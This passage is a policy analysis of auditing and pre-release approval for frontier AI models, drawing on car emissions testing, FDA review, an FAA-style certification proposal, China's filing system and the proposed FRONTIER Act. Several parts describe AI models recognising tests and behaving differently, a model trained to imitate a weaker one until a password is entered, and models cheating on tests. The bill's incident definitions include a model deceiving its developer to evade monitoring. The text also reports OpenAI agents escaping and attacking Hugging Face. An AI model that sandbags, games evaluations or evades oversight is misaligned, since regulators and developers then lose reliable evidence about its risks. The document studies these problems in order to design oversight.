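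Volkswagen has since paid more than €30 billion in fines, repairs and settlements. No European approval authority paid anything comparable, although a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that member states had failed to enforce the ban on defeat devices.

From September 2017, the European Union required new types of car to pass an additional emissions test, conducted on the road. Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which took effect in September 2020, requires each member state to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one check for every 40,000 vehicles registered there in the previous year. The European Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the Union and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

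Manufacturers can still choose which country to apply in. But a lenient authority is now less useful to them, because another country or the Commission may test the same car later.

### The FDA's third-party review

A company that wants to sell a moderate-risk medical device in the United States usually has to show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For some types of device, the company can send its evidence to a private reviewer that the FDA has accredited. The reviewer recommends a decision, and the FDA has 30 days to accept or reject the recommendation. When a company applies directly, the FDA usually aims to decide within 90 days of its own review time. A company that uses a private reviewer pays the reviewer instead of paying the FDA's fee.

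The reviewer and the FDA both read the manufacturer's evidence, and neither normally tests the device. FDA staff often reviewed the whole file again after the reviewer had done so, which used up much of the time the scheme was meant to save. In an agreement with industry covering 2018 to 2022, the FDA agreed to work towards ending routine re-reviews.

Rereading a file can still expose some kinds of fraud. In 2024, the FDA warned manufacturers that some outside testing laboratories had fabricated data or copied it from other devices' files. An agency that receives thousands of files can notice when two devices have identical results, but a private reviewer who sees only one of those files cannot. A public body that collected every frontier AI audit could make the same comparisons, though with far fewer files.

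### What a second check is worth

The value of a second check depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 models, 100 unacceptable and 900 sound. The audits catch 80% of the unacceptable models and wrongly fail 5% of the sound ones. That leaves 20 unacceptable models and 855 sound ones that pass, so 2.3% of the 875 passing models are unacceptable.

Suppose that a public body also runs its own, equally accurate check and that a model must pass both. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second catches 80% of the 20 unacceptable models that passed the first, leaving four. It also fails 5% of the 855 remaining sound models, leaving about 812. The share of passing models that are unacceptable falls to 0.5%, while the share of sound models that wrongly fail rises from 5% to 9.75%.

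| Arrangement | Unacceptable models that pass, out of 100 | Sound models that fail, out of 900 | Unacceptable share of models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Two independent checks | 4 | 88 | 0.5% |
| Public body rereads the file and always agrees | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Public body rereads the file, which reveals the flaw in 5 of the 20 missed models | 16 | 88 | 1.9% |
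| Developer that fails may try a second auditor | 36 | 2 | 3.9% |

If the public body only rereads the auditor's evidence, the gain can disappear. If the auditor missed a model's flaw because it never ran the right test, the file contains no sign of the flaw. The fourth row shows the result if the file reveals the flaw in five of the 20 missed models, the public body catches four of those five, and it raises as many false alarms as before.

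An independent check stops 16 more unacceptable models but also fails about 43 more sound ones. This is worthwhile if releasing an unacceptable model does more than about three times as much harm as wrongly holding back a sound one. Rereading also fails about 43 more sound models but stops only four more unacceptable ones, so the harm from releasing an unacceptable model would have to be more than ten times as great for rereading to be worthwhile.

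In the last row, a developer that fails an audit can take the same model to another auditor and needs only one pass. An unacceptable model then has a 36% chance of passing, up from 20%. A public body can prevent this by requiring auditors to report every engagement, including those that end in failure or that the developer cancels.

Frontier developers release far fewer than 1,000 models. If they released 20 a year and the same rates applied, a single audit would let through about one unacceptable model every 2.5 years. Two independent checks would let through about one every 12.5 years, but would wrongly fail nearly two sound models a year. Officials would hear from angry developers every year, but might go a decade without seeing a disaster they had failed to prevent. They would face pressure to relax the second check even if it was working well.

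### Changing versions

Some features of these schemes would suit frontier models. A public register could name the exact version the assessor tested and state any limits on the finding, as the FIPS list does. Reviewers could have the power to send a report back and demand more tests. Public bodies could also test models after release, as European authorities now do with cars.

Testing after release is especially important because an AI model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this, but a model could learn to do it without its developer intending it. If the auditor and the public body both use tests that the model recognises, both checks will fail. The nearest equivalent to a road test would be to examine records of the model in use, with protections for users' privacy.

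The older schemes work badly for products that change. Under FIPS 140, any change to a module outside the validation process voids its validation. When the vendor of a Common Criteria product releases a security patch, Patel writes, users can either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known weakness. An AI developer would face the same choice if its certificate covered only its existing safeguards and it discovered a new way around them.

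Delay makes this worse. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a developer releases a major model roughly every 110 days. At that rate, it would release between one and three more during a typical Common Criteria evaluation, and the certificate might arrive after most users had moved to a newer model.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, examining the company again after a major release or serious incident, and using automated monitoring to track faster changes. A certificate could likewise let a developer tighten a filter immediately but require a new check before the developer trained the model further or gave it a new tool. Someone would still have to confirm that the filter change did only what the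 developer said.

Users also need to know whether they have the certified version. Patel suggests giving devices a command that reports whether they are still in the configuration the laboratory evaluated. An AI company could similarly label a model's answers with the version and safeguards in use. This would be easier than for routers, because the company runs the model on its own computers and controls the settings. For the same reason, users would have little reason to trust the label unless an outsider could check it against the company's systems.

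Patel also raises the possibility of certifying the process that produces new versions and testing a sample of them. This would suit a company that updates its model every week, but the certificate would provide less information about the version a customer was using.

### No agreed test standard

A FIPS reviewer works from a published list of requirements and the evidence a laboratory must supply for each. Reviewers can disagree about details but still see whether the laboratory did the required test. Patel points out that this approach works only if someone can list what a product should do. A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from data, and it isn't clear what security requirements it should meet or how a laboratory should test them.

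Without such a list, a public body reviewing an AI audit can check whether the auditor followed its own plan, but has little basis for saying that the plan was wrong. Like the rejected password, a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question is hard to interpret, because the transcript alone may not show why the model refused.

Repeating some of an assessor's tests is therefore a better use of public effort than a long review of the paperwork, at least until standards improve. Stein and colleagues recommend that public institutes review audits by different assessors and point to the best practices among them. An institute could do both by rerunning each assessor's most important test with its own tasks and settings. If the results differed, the institute and the assessor would learn about the method as well as the model.

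### Few qualified laboratories

The FIPS programme has struggled with the number of files it must review. Frontier AI would produce far fewer files, but reviewing each one would require rarer skills, and the public body would compete with auditors and developers for specialists. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. The FIPS programme already collects a fee from the laboratory before reviewing many of its files.

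A small field also makes independence harder. Assessors often share software, tasks and former colleagues. An error in a popular tool, such as the UK institute's Inspect, or in a shared set of tasks could affect several assessments. Two assessors with different owners might then miss the same flaw, and the second check would provide much less assurance than the calculation suggests. A public body could reduce this risk by keeping some of its own tests secret and using staff who had no part in designing the auditor's tests.

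No one knows whether an AI audit catches 80% of unacceptable models. The FIPS programme can test a laboratory seeking accreditation by giving it a specimen module and judging its report. An AI institute could similarly train a model with a hidden flaw and ask several assessors to examine it without telling them what the flaw is. If four out of five found it, that would be some evidence for a detection rate of about 80%, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The institute could also include models with no planted flaw to see how often assessors raise false alarms.

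## Using assessments to approve a model before release

A legislature has to decide what legal effect an assessment has. A developer might need a favourable report before it can release a model, or might need one only if somebody sues years later. This choice matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for frontier models.

### Who has to prove what

An assessment can have four main legal effects.

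| Legal effect | What the developer can do | Who has to prove what | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of release | Release the model only after the regulator gives permission | The developer must show that the model meets the standard | The model stays off the market |
| Presumption of compliance | Release the model and rely on a favourable assessment | The regulator, or whoever sues, must show that the developer broke the rule despite the assessment | The law treats the developer as compliant |
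| Evidence in court | Release the model | The person suing must usually show that the developer was careless, and either side may cite the assessment | The developer usually wins |
| Trigger for investigation | Release the model | The regulator must prove a violation, but an unfavourable assessment lets it demand more evidence | The model usually stays on the market |

Under California's SB 813, audits count only as evidence, after legislators dropped an earlier plan for them to create a legal presumption. Under European law, an investigation can also end in an order to withdraw a model, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would include that power.

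In the invented trial of 200 novices, the estimated gain from using the model was five percentage points, with a confidence interval from minus 7 to plus 17. Suppose the legal limit is ten. If the developer must show that the true gain is below ten points before release, the model stays off the market, because the gain could be 17. If the regulator must instead show that the gain is ten or more before withdrawing it, the model stays on sale, because the gain could be zero.

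Whoever has the burden of proof also has to pay for a better trial. If the measured gain stayed at five points, ruling out a gain of ten would take about 570 novices in each group instead of 100.

In the United States, requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model raises a First Amendment question, because courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak, and a model's output may count as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval requirement would be lawful even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the procedure gives developers enough safeguards. That argument depends on the details of the procedure. A scheme with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would be easier to defend than one that let officials delay a decision indefinitely.

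### A permit at every stage

The most complete plan for approving models before release is *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), by a Harvard undergraduate. It is based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on requirements and tests, the manufacturer runs the tests, and it can sell the aircraft once the FAA accepts the results. Under the plan, a new agency would use the same process for any AI model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 operations.

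| Phase | What the developer provides | What it needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | A report of how much computing it plans to use | Entry into the full process, if the plan exceeds the threshold |
| Before training | The model's design and data, a timetable, predicted abilities at several points in training, safety measures and data-centre security | A training authorisation |
| Training | Test results at each of those points, and a plan for the final tests | Official acceptance of the requirements, the test plan and the final model |
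| Showing compliance | Results of the planned tests, and an argument that they meet each requirement | A deployment card stating how it may release the model, and instructions for keeping it safe |
| After release | Incident reports, notice of changes and repeated tests | Continued compliance, or the agency can suspend or revoke the approval |

The most original part is that, before training, the developer forecasts how the model will score at each point, with a margin of error. If the model scores above that margin, the developer has to revise its forecasts and may have to tighten security. A board of officials and independent experts could pause the run if, for example, a model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training and was still improving fast. Developers would have a reason to forecast accurately, since a high forecast would mean expensive precautions and a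 low one could lead to a pause.

During training, the agency would write a "certification basis", the list of requirements the model must meet. In aviation, these requirements are exact. For instance, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet upwards during take-off. Aviation officials also add special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 for the Airbus A380. After training, the agency would get full access to the model and repeat a sample of the developer's tests, ideally without revealing which ones it had chosen.

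Salvador thinks approval suits frontier AI because few companies can afford to train the largest models, they all work in roughly the same order, and a company that needs permission has a reason to share what it knows about risk. But the requirements are difficult to write, because each must be specific and have a reliable test, and together they must cover everything that could make the model unfit for release. He also wants better evaluation methods and better tracking of large computing clusters before any government relies on the scheme.

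### Salvador's doubts, and what has changed since 2024

Salvador discusses thirteen challenges and rates five of them "deep", meaning that approval needs significant further work on them to succeed. One of the five is that nobody may be able to write a complete list of requirements for a technology whose worst harms have not happened yet. Another is that tests may be too unreliable to show that a model meets the requirements. The FAA can require that a commercial space launch cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties, but no one can calculate such a figure for a frontier model.

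He also worries that developers will secretly use unapproved models, that a fixed computing threshold will stop catching dangerous models, and that the process will slow American companies too much. Officials might not test the right model, since researchers have shown that a developer could train a model to imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password.

Despite these doubts, Salvador concludes that an approval scheme can guarantee security and establish safety with confidence. His analysis supports the weaker claim that approval could work if researchers first solve several problems that were open in 2024.

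Some of those problems have become harder. Salvador expected each developer to release a new generation of models every one to two years. Gomez and colleagues estimate one major model roughly every 110 days, and at that pace the agency would receive three to seven times as many applications. Salvador also cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10^24 in December 2026, and a model with that ability would fall outside the scheme.

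The legal basis for the threshold has also weakened. Salvador took the threshold from a 2023 order by President Biden, which also required companies to report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the June 2026 order created only a voluntary review.

Evaluators have made progress mostly in showing that a model is dangerous. The UK institute's December tests left little doubt that OpenAI's Astra models could take over a hardened network. Approving a model would require evidence that it is safe, but low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to trust now that models cheat on tests and reason about whether they are being tested. A regulator today would therefore have better grounds for refusing some models than for approving the rest.

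### China's filing system

China has the nearest working equivalent. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must assess the security of such a service and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, through a local office. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of what governments can do about AI risk, groups filing with licensing and approval. A filing works much like a permit because an unfiled service risks removal.

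The assessment follows a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard builds on a 2024 technical document that, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, set the criteria for the assessment. A 2023 draft of that document, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, let providers assess themselves or hire a third party. Third-party assessment is still optional, judging by AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

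Officials use the standard as a reference for managing filings. Under its main requirements, a provider must:

- sample each source of training data, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy";
- ensure that at least 90% of sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks;
- refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and answer all others; and
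- check regularly for security flaws and for backdoors, which are hidden ways to change a model's behaviour.

The CAC had 64 generative AI services on file by December 2023, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily. It had 796 by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, and added 72 more in March and April. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are among them, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). Applications that run on a model already on file can use a lighter process and register with a local office, and 481 had done so by February 2026.

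A live service must display its filing or registration number. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the CAC may take down a public service that has not filed, especially if it has many users or produces illegal content. App stores must check compliance before listing a service. Companion chatbots that reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users, must also undergo security assessments by the CAC.

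The filing system covers very little catastrophic risk. In its notes on a 2024 draft of the standard, CSET wrote that the draft was mainly meant to stop models from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for offensive text, but a model that gave useful help with a biological weapon one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. The standard also applies only to services for the public, so it does not cover models a company keeps for its own staff. CSET doubts that officials can enforce even the stricter existing rules while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

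Chinese officials have considered larger risks outside the filing standard. AsiaOne reports that safety frameworks issued under the CAC's guidance in 2024 and 2025 describe AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. Joint guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that authorities have started to build a safety benchmark for AI models. This work could eventually supply tests of dangerous abilities, but the numerical limits in the filing standard concern content.

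China still seems some way from passing a general AI law. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a broad clause on monitoring and assessing AI risk, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. In March the head of the national legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) lists drafts from the committee's annual plan on subjects such as finance and childcare, but none on AI. But the State Council, China's cabinet, promised in its own 2026 plan to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, in a translation published by National Law Review.

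### The objections to approval

Approval takes time. Salvador reports that the FDA's median review of a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but a frontier developer would release about three major models in 11 months. Officials could save time by agreeing on tests during training and checking results as they arrive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing approval gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need permission for some runs. The paper argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little work because companies already plan these runs carefully. This is a good answer to complaints about paperwork, but developers would still have to wait for a decision.

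Regulators would do better to grant conditional permission, letting a developer release a model to a limited group of vetted users while officials finish their tests. Hospitals and security teams would get the benefits early, and a mistake would reach fewer people than in a general release.

The law would also have to specify what happens when officials miss a deadline. In 1937 an untested medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1962 Congress gave the agency more time and made companies wait for its approval. If models are approved automatically when a deadline passes, an overworked agency will let through models it has not examined, but if companies have to wait for a decision, the agency can block a safe model by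 doing nothing. Letting the limited release continue until officials decide would avoid both outcomes.

An approval agency also needs many skilled staff. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, and the FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, slightly more than half of it from industry fees. Salvador expects an AI agency to need far less, because it would review only a few applications at a time. The CAC now processes about 36 filings a month, but it can rely on providers' own assessments and a fixed list of content risks, which would not be enough for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

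A government with few experts could require approval only for the most dangerous abilities, let private assessors gather most of the evidence, and charge fees to pay the officials who check it. The regulator would have to choose the assessors itself, or developers could pick lenient ones.

Large companies might benefit from an approval system that burdens their smaller rivals. Salvador cites research suggesting that established producers get faster approvals with less evidence. He rates the problem "shallow", because only the largest companies would cross the computing threshold and subsidies could help new companies. But he also cites a forecast that training a model with the abilities expected at the threshold will cost $1 million by 2028, down from more than $150 million in 2024. If the agency lowers the threshold to keep catching such models, small companies will need approval too.

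Officials can also become too accommodating towards a company they regulate for years. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from one of its requirements, and during certification it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Two 737 MAX crashes abroad killed 346 people. Salvador presents the FAA as a success without counting those deaths, because his figure of two deaths between 2010 and the time he wrote covers only American commercial aviation. China's filing standard raises a similar concern, since Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. They presumably contributed expertise, but they also had a reason to keep the requirements easy to meet. An agency could reduce the risk by publishing its reasons for every exemption and making officials wait before they take jobs with developers.

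A permit to release a model also comes too late to prevent harm from internal use. Employees may use a finished model for months before release, and someone may steal it. AsiaOne attributes the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to "escaped OpenAI agents", and it is unclear whether a rule about selling models would have stopped it. Slow approval could even increase the danger, because the developer would have sole use of its most capable model for longer.

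Salvador would therefore require permission before training and treat internal use as a form of deployment that needs separate approval. A law could let staff test a new model freely but require conditional permission before they use it for ordinary work, with monitoring and limits on what agents can access. He rates secret use as a deep challenge because violations would be hard to detect, though inspectors and whistleblowers would catch some. Developers would also have a reason to comply, because they would soon need approval for another model and could expect closer scrutiny if officials had caught them cheating.

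An approval can go out of date. If a developer updates a model every week, and each update has a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard the regulator relied on, the chance that at least one update breaks a safeguard within a year is 41%. But requiring full approval for every update would delay urgent fixes. Salvador would let the developer notify the regulator of a safety fix and keep the model in use while testers repeated a sample of the evaluations.

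A more general solution is to define in advance which changes a developer only has to report, which need new tests and which need new approval. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for changes within the plan. A similar system for AI would also need a limit on the total change since the last full review, or a developer could transform a model through a series of small updates.

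A model can also become more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing, because someone else can build better software around it. Salvador proposes retesting approved models periodically with the latest techniques. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a machine-readable score for each use of an AI system, so that permission could change continuously. For example, a regulator could suspend a model's use in power stations but still allow its use for translation. The score would become outdated, however, unless the tests behind it were kept up to date.

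## The FRONTIER Act: a proposed United States chain from licensed auditor to stop order

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would let developers release models without prior approval. But the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, and the Secretary of Commerce could order a stop to a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No American law in force links a private assessor's report to such an order.

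Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to Obernolte's press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before one of them, Energy and Commerce.

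In September, ten House members, including both sponsors, urged House leaders to act on AI after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor. By November, the FRONTIER Act also faced competing plans in the House.

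### The June draft

The bill began as part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft covered workforce training and international standards as well as frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also provided for the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that the later bill would license.

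Critics objected most to its preemption clause, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the preemption would make it do more harm than good.

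The sponsors then narrowed the ban to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate companies that use AI. In *What They're Saying*, Trahan's collection of endorsements, Bullock now calls the bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced, though still flawed.

The narrower ban has no expiry date, so it could last much longer than the one in the draft. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the ban's targets. A state might argue that a ban on "new" obligations spares laws already in force, and a court would have to decide. California's register of auditors has a better chance of surviving, because it imposes duties on auditors and the federal ban protects only developers.

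### Three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include the developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
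| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

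Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

Counting expenditure is sensible, because a company can build a dangerous model long before it has many customers. But a developer has to exceed both the spending and the revenue thresholds. A company that spent $12 billion on models for its own research and earned $1 billion would not need an IVO. One that earned $40 million would not even need a safety framework, however much it spent. These companies might keep their most capable models in-house, where outsiders know least about them. Congress could cover them by making high spending sufficient on its own.

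The bill also defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition leaves out a parent company that owns an AI developer directly. The sponsors presumably didn't intend this, since it would let a rich parent keep its revenue out of the calculation.

### Two checks on the largest companies

A very large developer would need two outside reviews, one of compliance and one of adequacy.

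| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party, without a licence | An IVO with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |
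| When the duty begins | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the government first licenses an IVO with room for a client |

A developer that crosses a threshold later would have at least 90 days to hire the assessor it needs.

The compliance audit closely follows Illinois' SB 315, including its rules on the contents of the report, financial interests and fees. The federal version gives the auditor a right to interview staff and examine systems, while the Illinois law mentions only materials. Neither specifies a level of assurance.

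The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine risks from models the developer uses only internally. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. An IVO officer would have to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

Sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time would remove a weakness of voluntary assessments such as METR's, which OpenAI could read and comment on before publication. An IVO might still show a developer its draft, since the bill doesn't forbid it, but the developer could not keep the final report from officials.

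The developer would still choose its IVO and, presumably, pay it. The bill bans result-dependent fees for compliance auditors but not for IVOs, whose conflicts of interest it leaves to later regulations. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report. The regulations could require fixed terms and make a developer explain to the government why it changed IVOs.

### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

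A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer;
- how it would recommend fixes and check that the developer had made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- any subcontractors it would use; and
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

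Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Panels of experts could advise on particular risks.

The finding about the plan is far more demanding than California's criteria for designating an IVO. It may be too demanding, because no known set of tests can ensure that a frontier model is safe. Officials who applied the wording strictly might license nobody, so to license any IVO they might have to accept a respectable plan whose evidence falls short of the statute.

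The independence finding has a similar problem. Few companies would meet the threshold for a very large developer, so most of an IVO's income might come from two or three of them. The Under Secretary would have to decide how much of its income an IVO could get from one client and still count as independent.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it seriously departed from that plan, or if a change compromised its independence. An IVO would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete or if it failed in its statutory duties.

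Under the most unusual ground for revocation, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. A second assessment could expose the failure before any disaster occurred. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make them.

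This gives an IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses, though it might also encourage defensive advice. An IVO that recommends 200 fixes is more likely to have mentioned the one that later matters, but the developer will find it harder to tell which are urgent. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations and explain which are necessary.

Revocation would also be awkward in a small market. If only two IVOs had licences and the Under Secretary revoked the licence of one, all its clients would have to move to the other, which might not have enough staff to serve them. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

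### One adverse report, from March to August

Suppose an IVO finds that a very large developer monitors its internal AI agents poorly. The IVO recommends that the company log everything the agents do and require a person to approve any access to model weights. The company, findings and dates are invented, but the deadlines follow the bill.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
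| 15 March | Deadline for the developer to tell the IVO what it has done or will do |
| 22 March | Deadline for the IVO's signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 March | Deadline for the developer to send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report |
| 10 April | The IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
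| 13 April | Deadline for the IVO to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who issues a provisional order that day |
| 23 April | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 23 May | Deadline for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on the last day |
| 27 May | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional order would lapse |
| 25 August | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

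In March, the developer agrees to keep the logs but refuses to put a person in charge of access to the weights. The IVO's opinion is that this is not enough. The Under Secretary will learn of the disagreement by 31 March, but the public may not, because the developer has to publish the original report but not its reply or the IVO's opinion.

The developer also wouldn't necessarily break the law by refusing to make a recommended fix. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file on time, but it doesn't list failing to make a recommended fix as a violation. If the danger is serious but not imminent, the developer could file every document on time and leave the weakness in place.

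The Under Secretary could reduce this gap by using the regulations on safety frameworks to require that every framework include a promise to carry out an IVO's necessary fixes. A developer that refused would then break its own framework, a violation that carries the same daily penalty. It would be safer for the bill to impose the duty directly and give developers a quick appeal when they think the IVO is wrong.

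The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding, check a fix or respond to a serious incident. This resembles the repeat checks in Gujarat, but the bill does not require a set number of extra assessments or a different IVO to carry them out. It also does not expressly require the Under Secretary to review or confirm IVO reports, so the government would license the assessor and receive its findings without certifying them.

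If an IVO determined that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, or that its recommended fixes were no longer adequate, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days rather than wait six months. The developer would then have seven days to reply, and the IVO seven more to give its opinion. The Under Secretary would receive the reply and the opinion within 21 days of the developer receiving the report.

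The developer could redact trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information from the public version of the report. Federal officials could demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials. If a federal official or participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have to review it within 30 days. When OpenAI edited METR's report, METR had no comparable official to review the edits.

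### The emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model. In the example, the order might let the developer keep selling the model but bar its agents from the computers that hold the weights. The Secretary could decline to act on an IVO's referral, or issue an order without one.

A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could act immediately if there were no time. The order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

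At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but the Secretary would also make the final decision and could choose the hearing officer. The developer could not challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. Even then, the order would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. A mistaken provisional order could therefore keep a model off the market for more than six weeks before a court considered whether the evidence supported it.

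Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. The order would cover modified copies of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a developer from evading the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

The word "imminent" is a weaker limit than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. A present risk therefore meets the definition even if the harm isn't close, so a Secretary could argue that any model with a serious existing risk qualifies. Judges might read "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress could settle the question by stating how soon or how likely the harm must be.

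The bill also tries to prevent officials from bypassing these procedures. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. This rule might have affected the export controls that the White House used against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the clause would probably not cover officials who cited a different reason, such as ordinary competition with a foreign power.

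### Release without permission

The FRONTIER Act would not require a developer to get approval from an official or an IVO before releasing a model. The developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, before or at release, that describes the model's intended uses and the results of the developer's risk assessments.

Large developers would have to register every year before they could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This is the closest the bill comes to a permit, but officials could not reject a filing because a model looks dangerous. Developers would file names, addresses, owners and contact details, and pay a fee. Operating without a current filing would cost $10,000 a day.

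The timing of IVO reports also depends on the calendar and the IVO's judgement, not on model releases. At the current pace, a developer could release one or two major models between six-monthly reports. A supplemental report might reveal a problem sooner, but only if the IVO had already examined the new model closely enough to find it.

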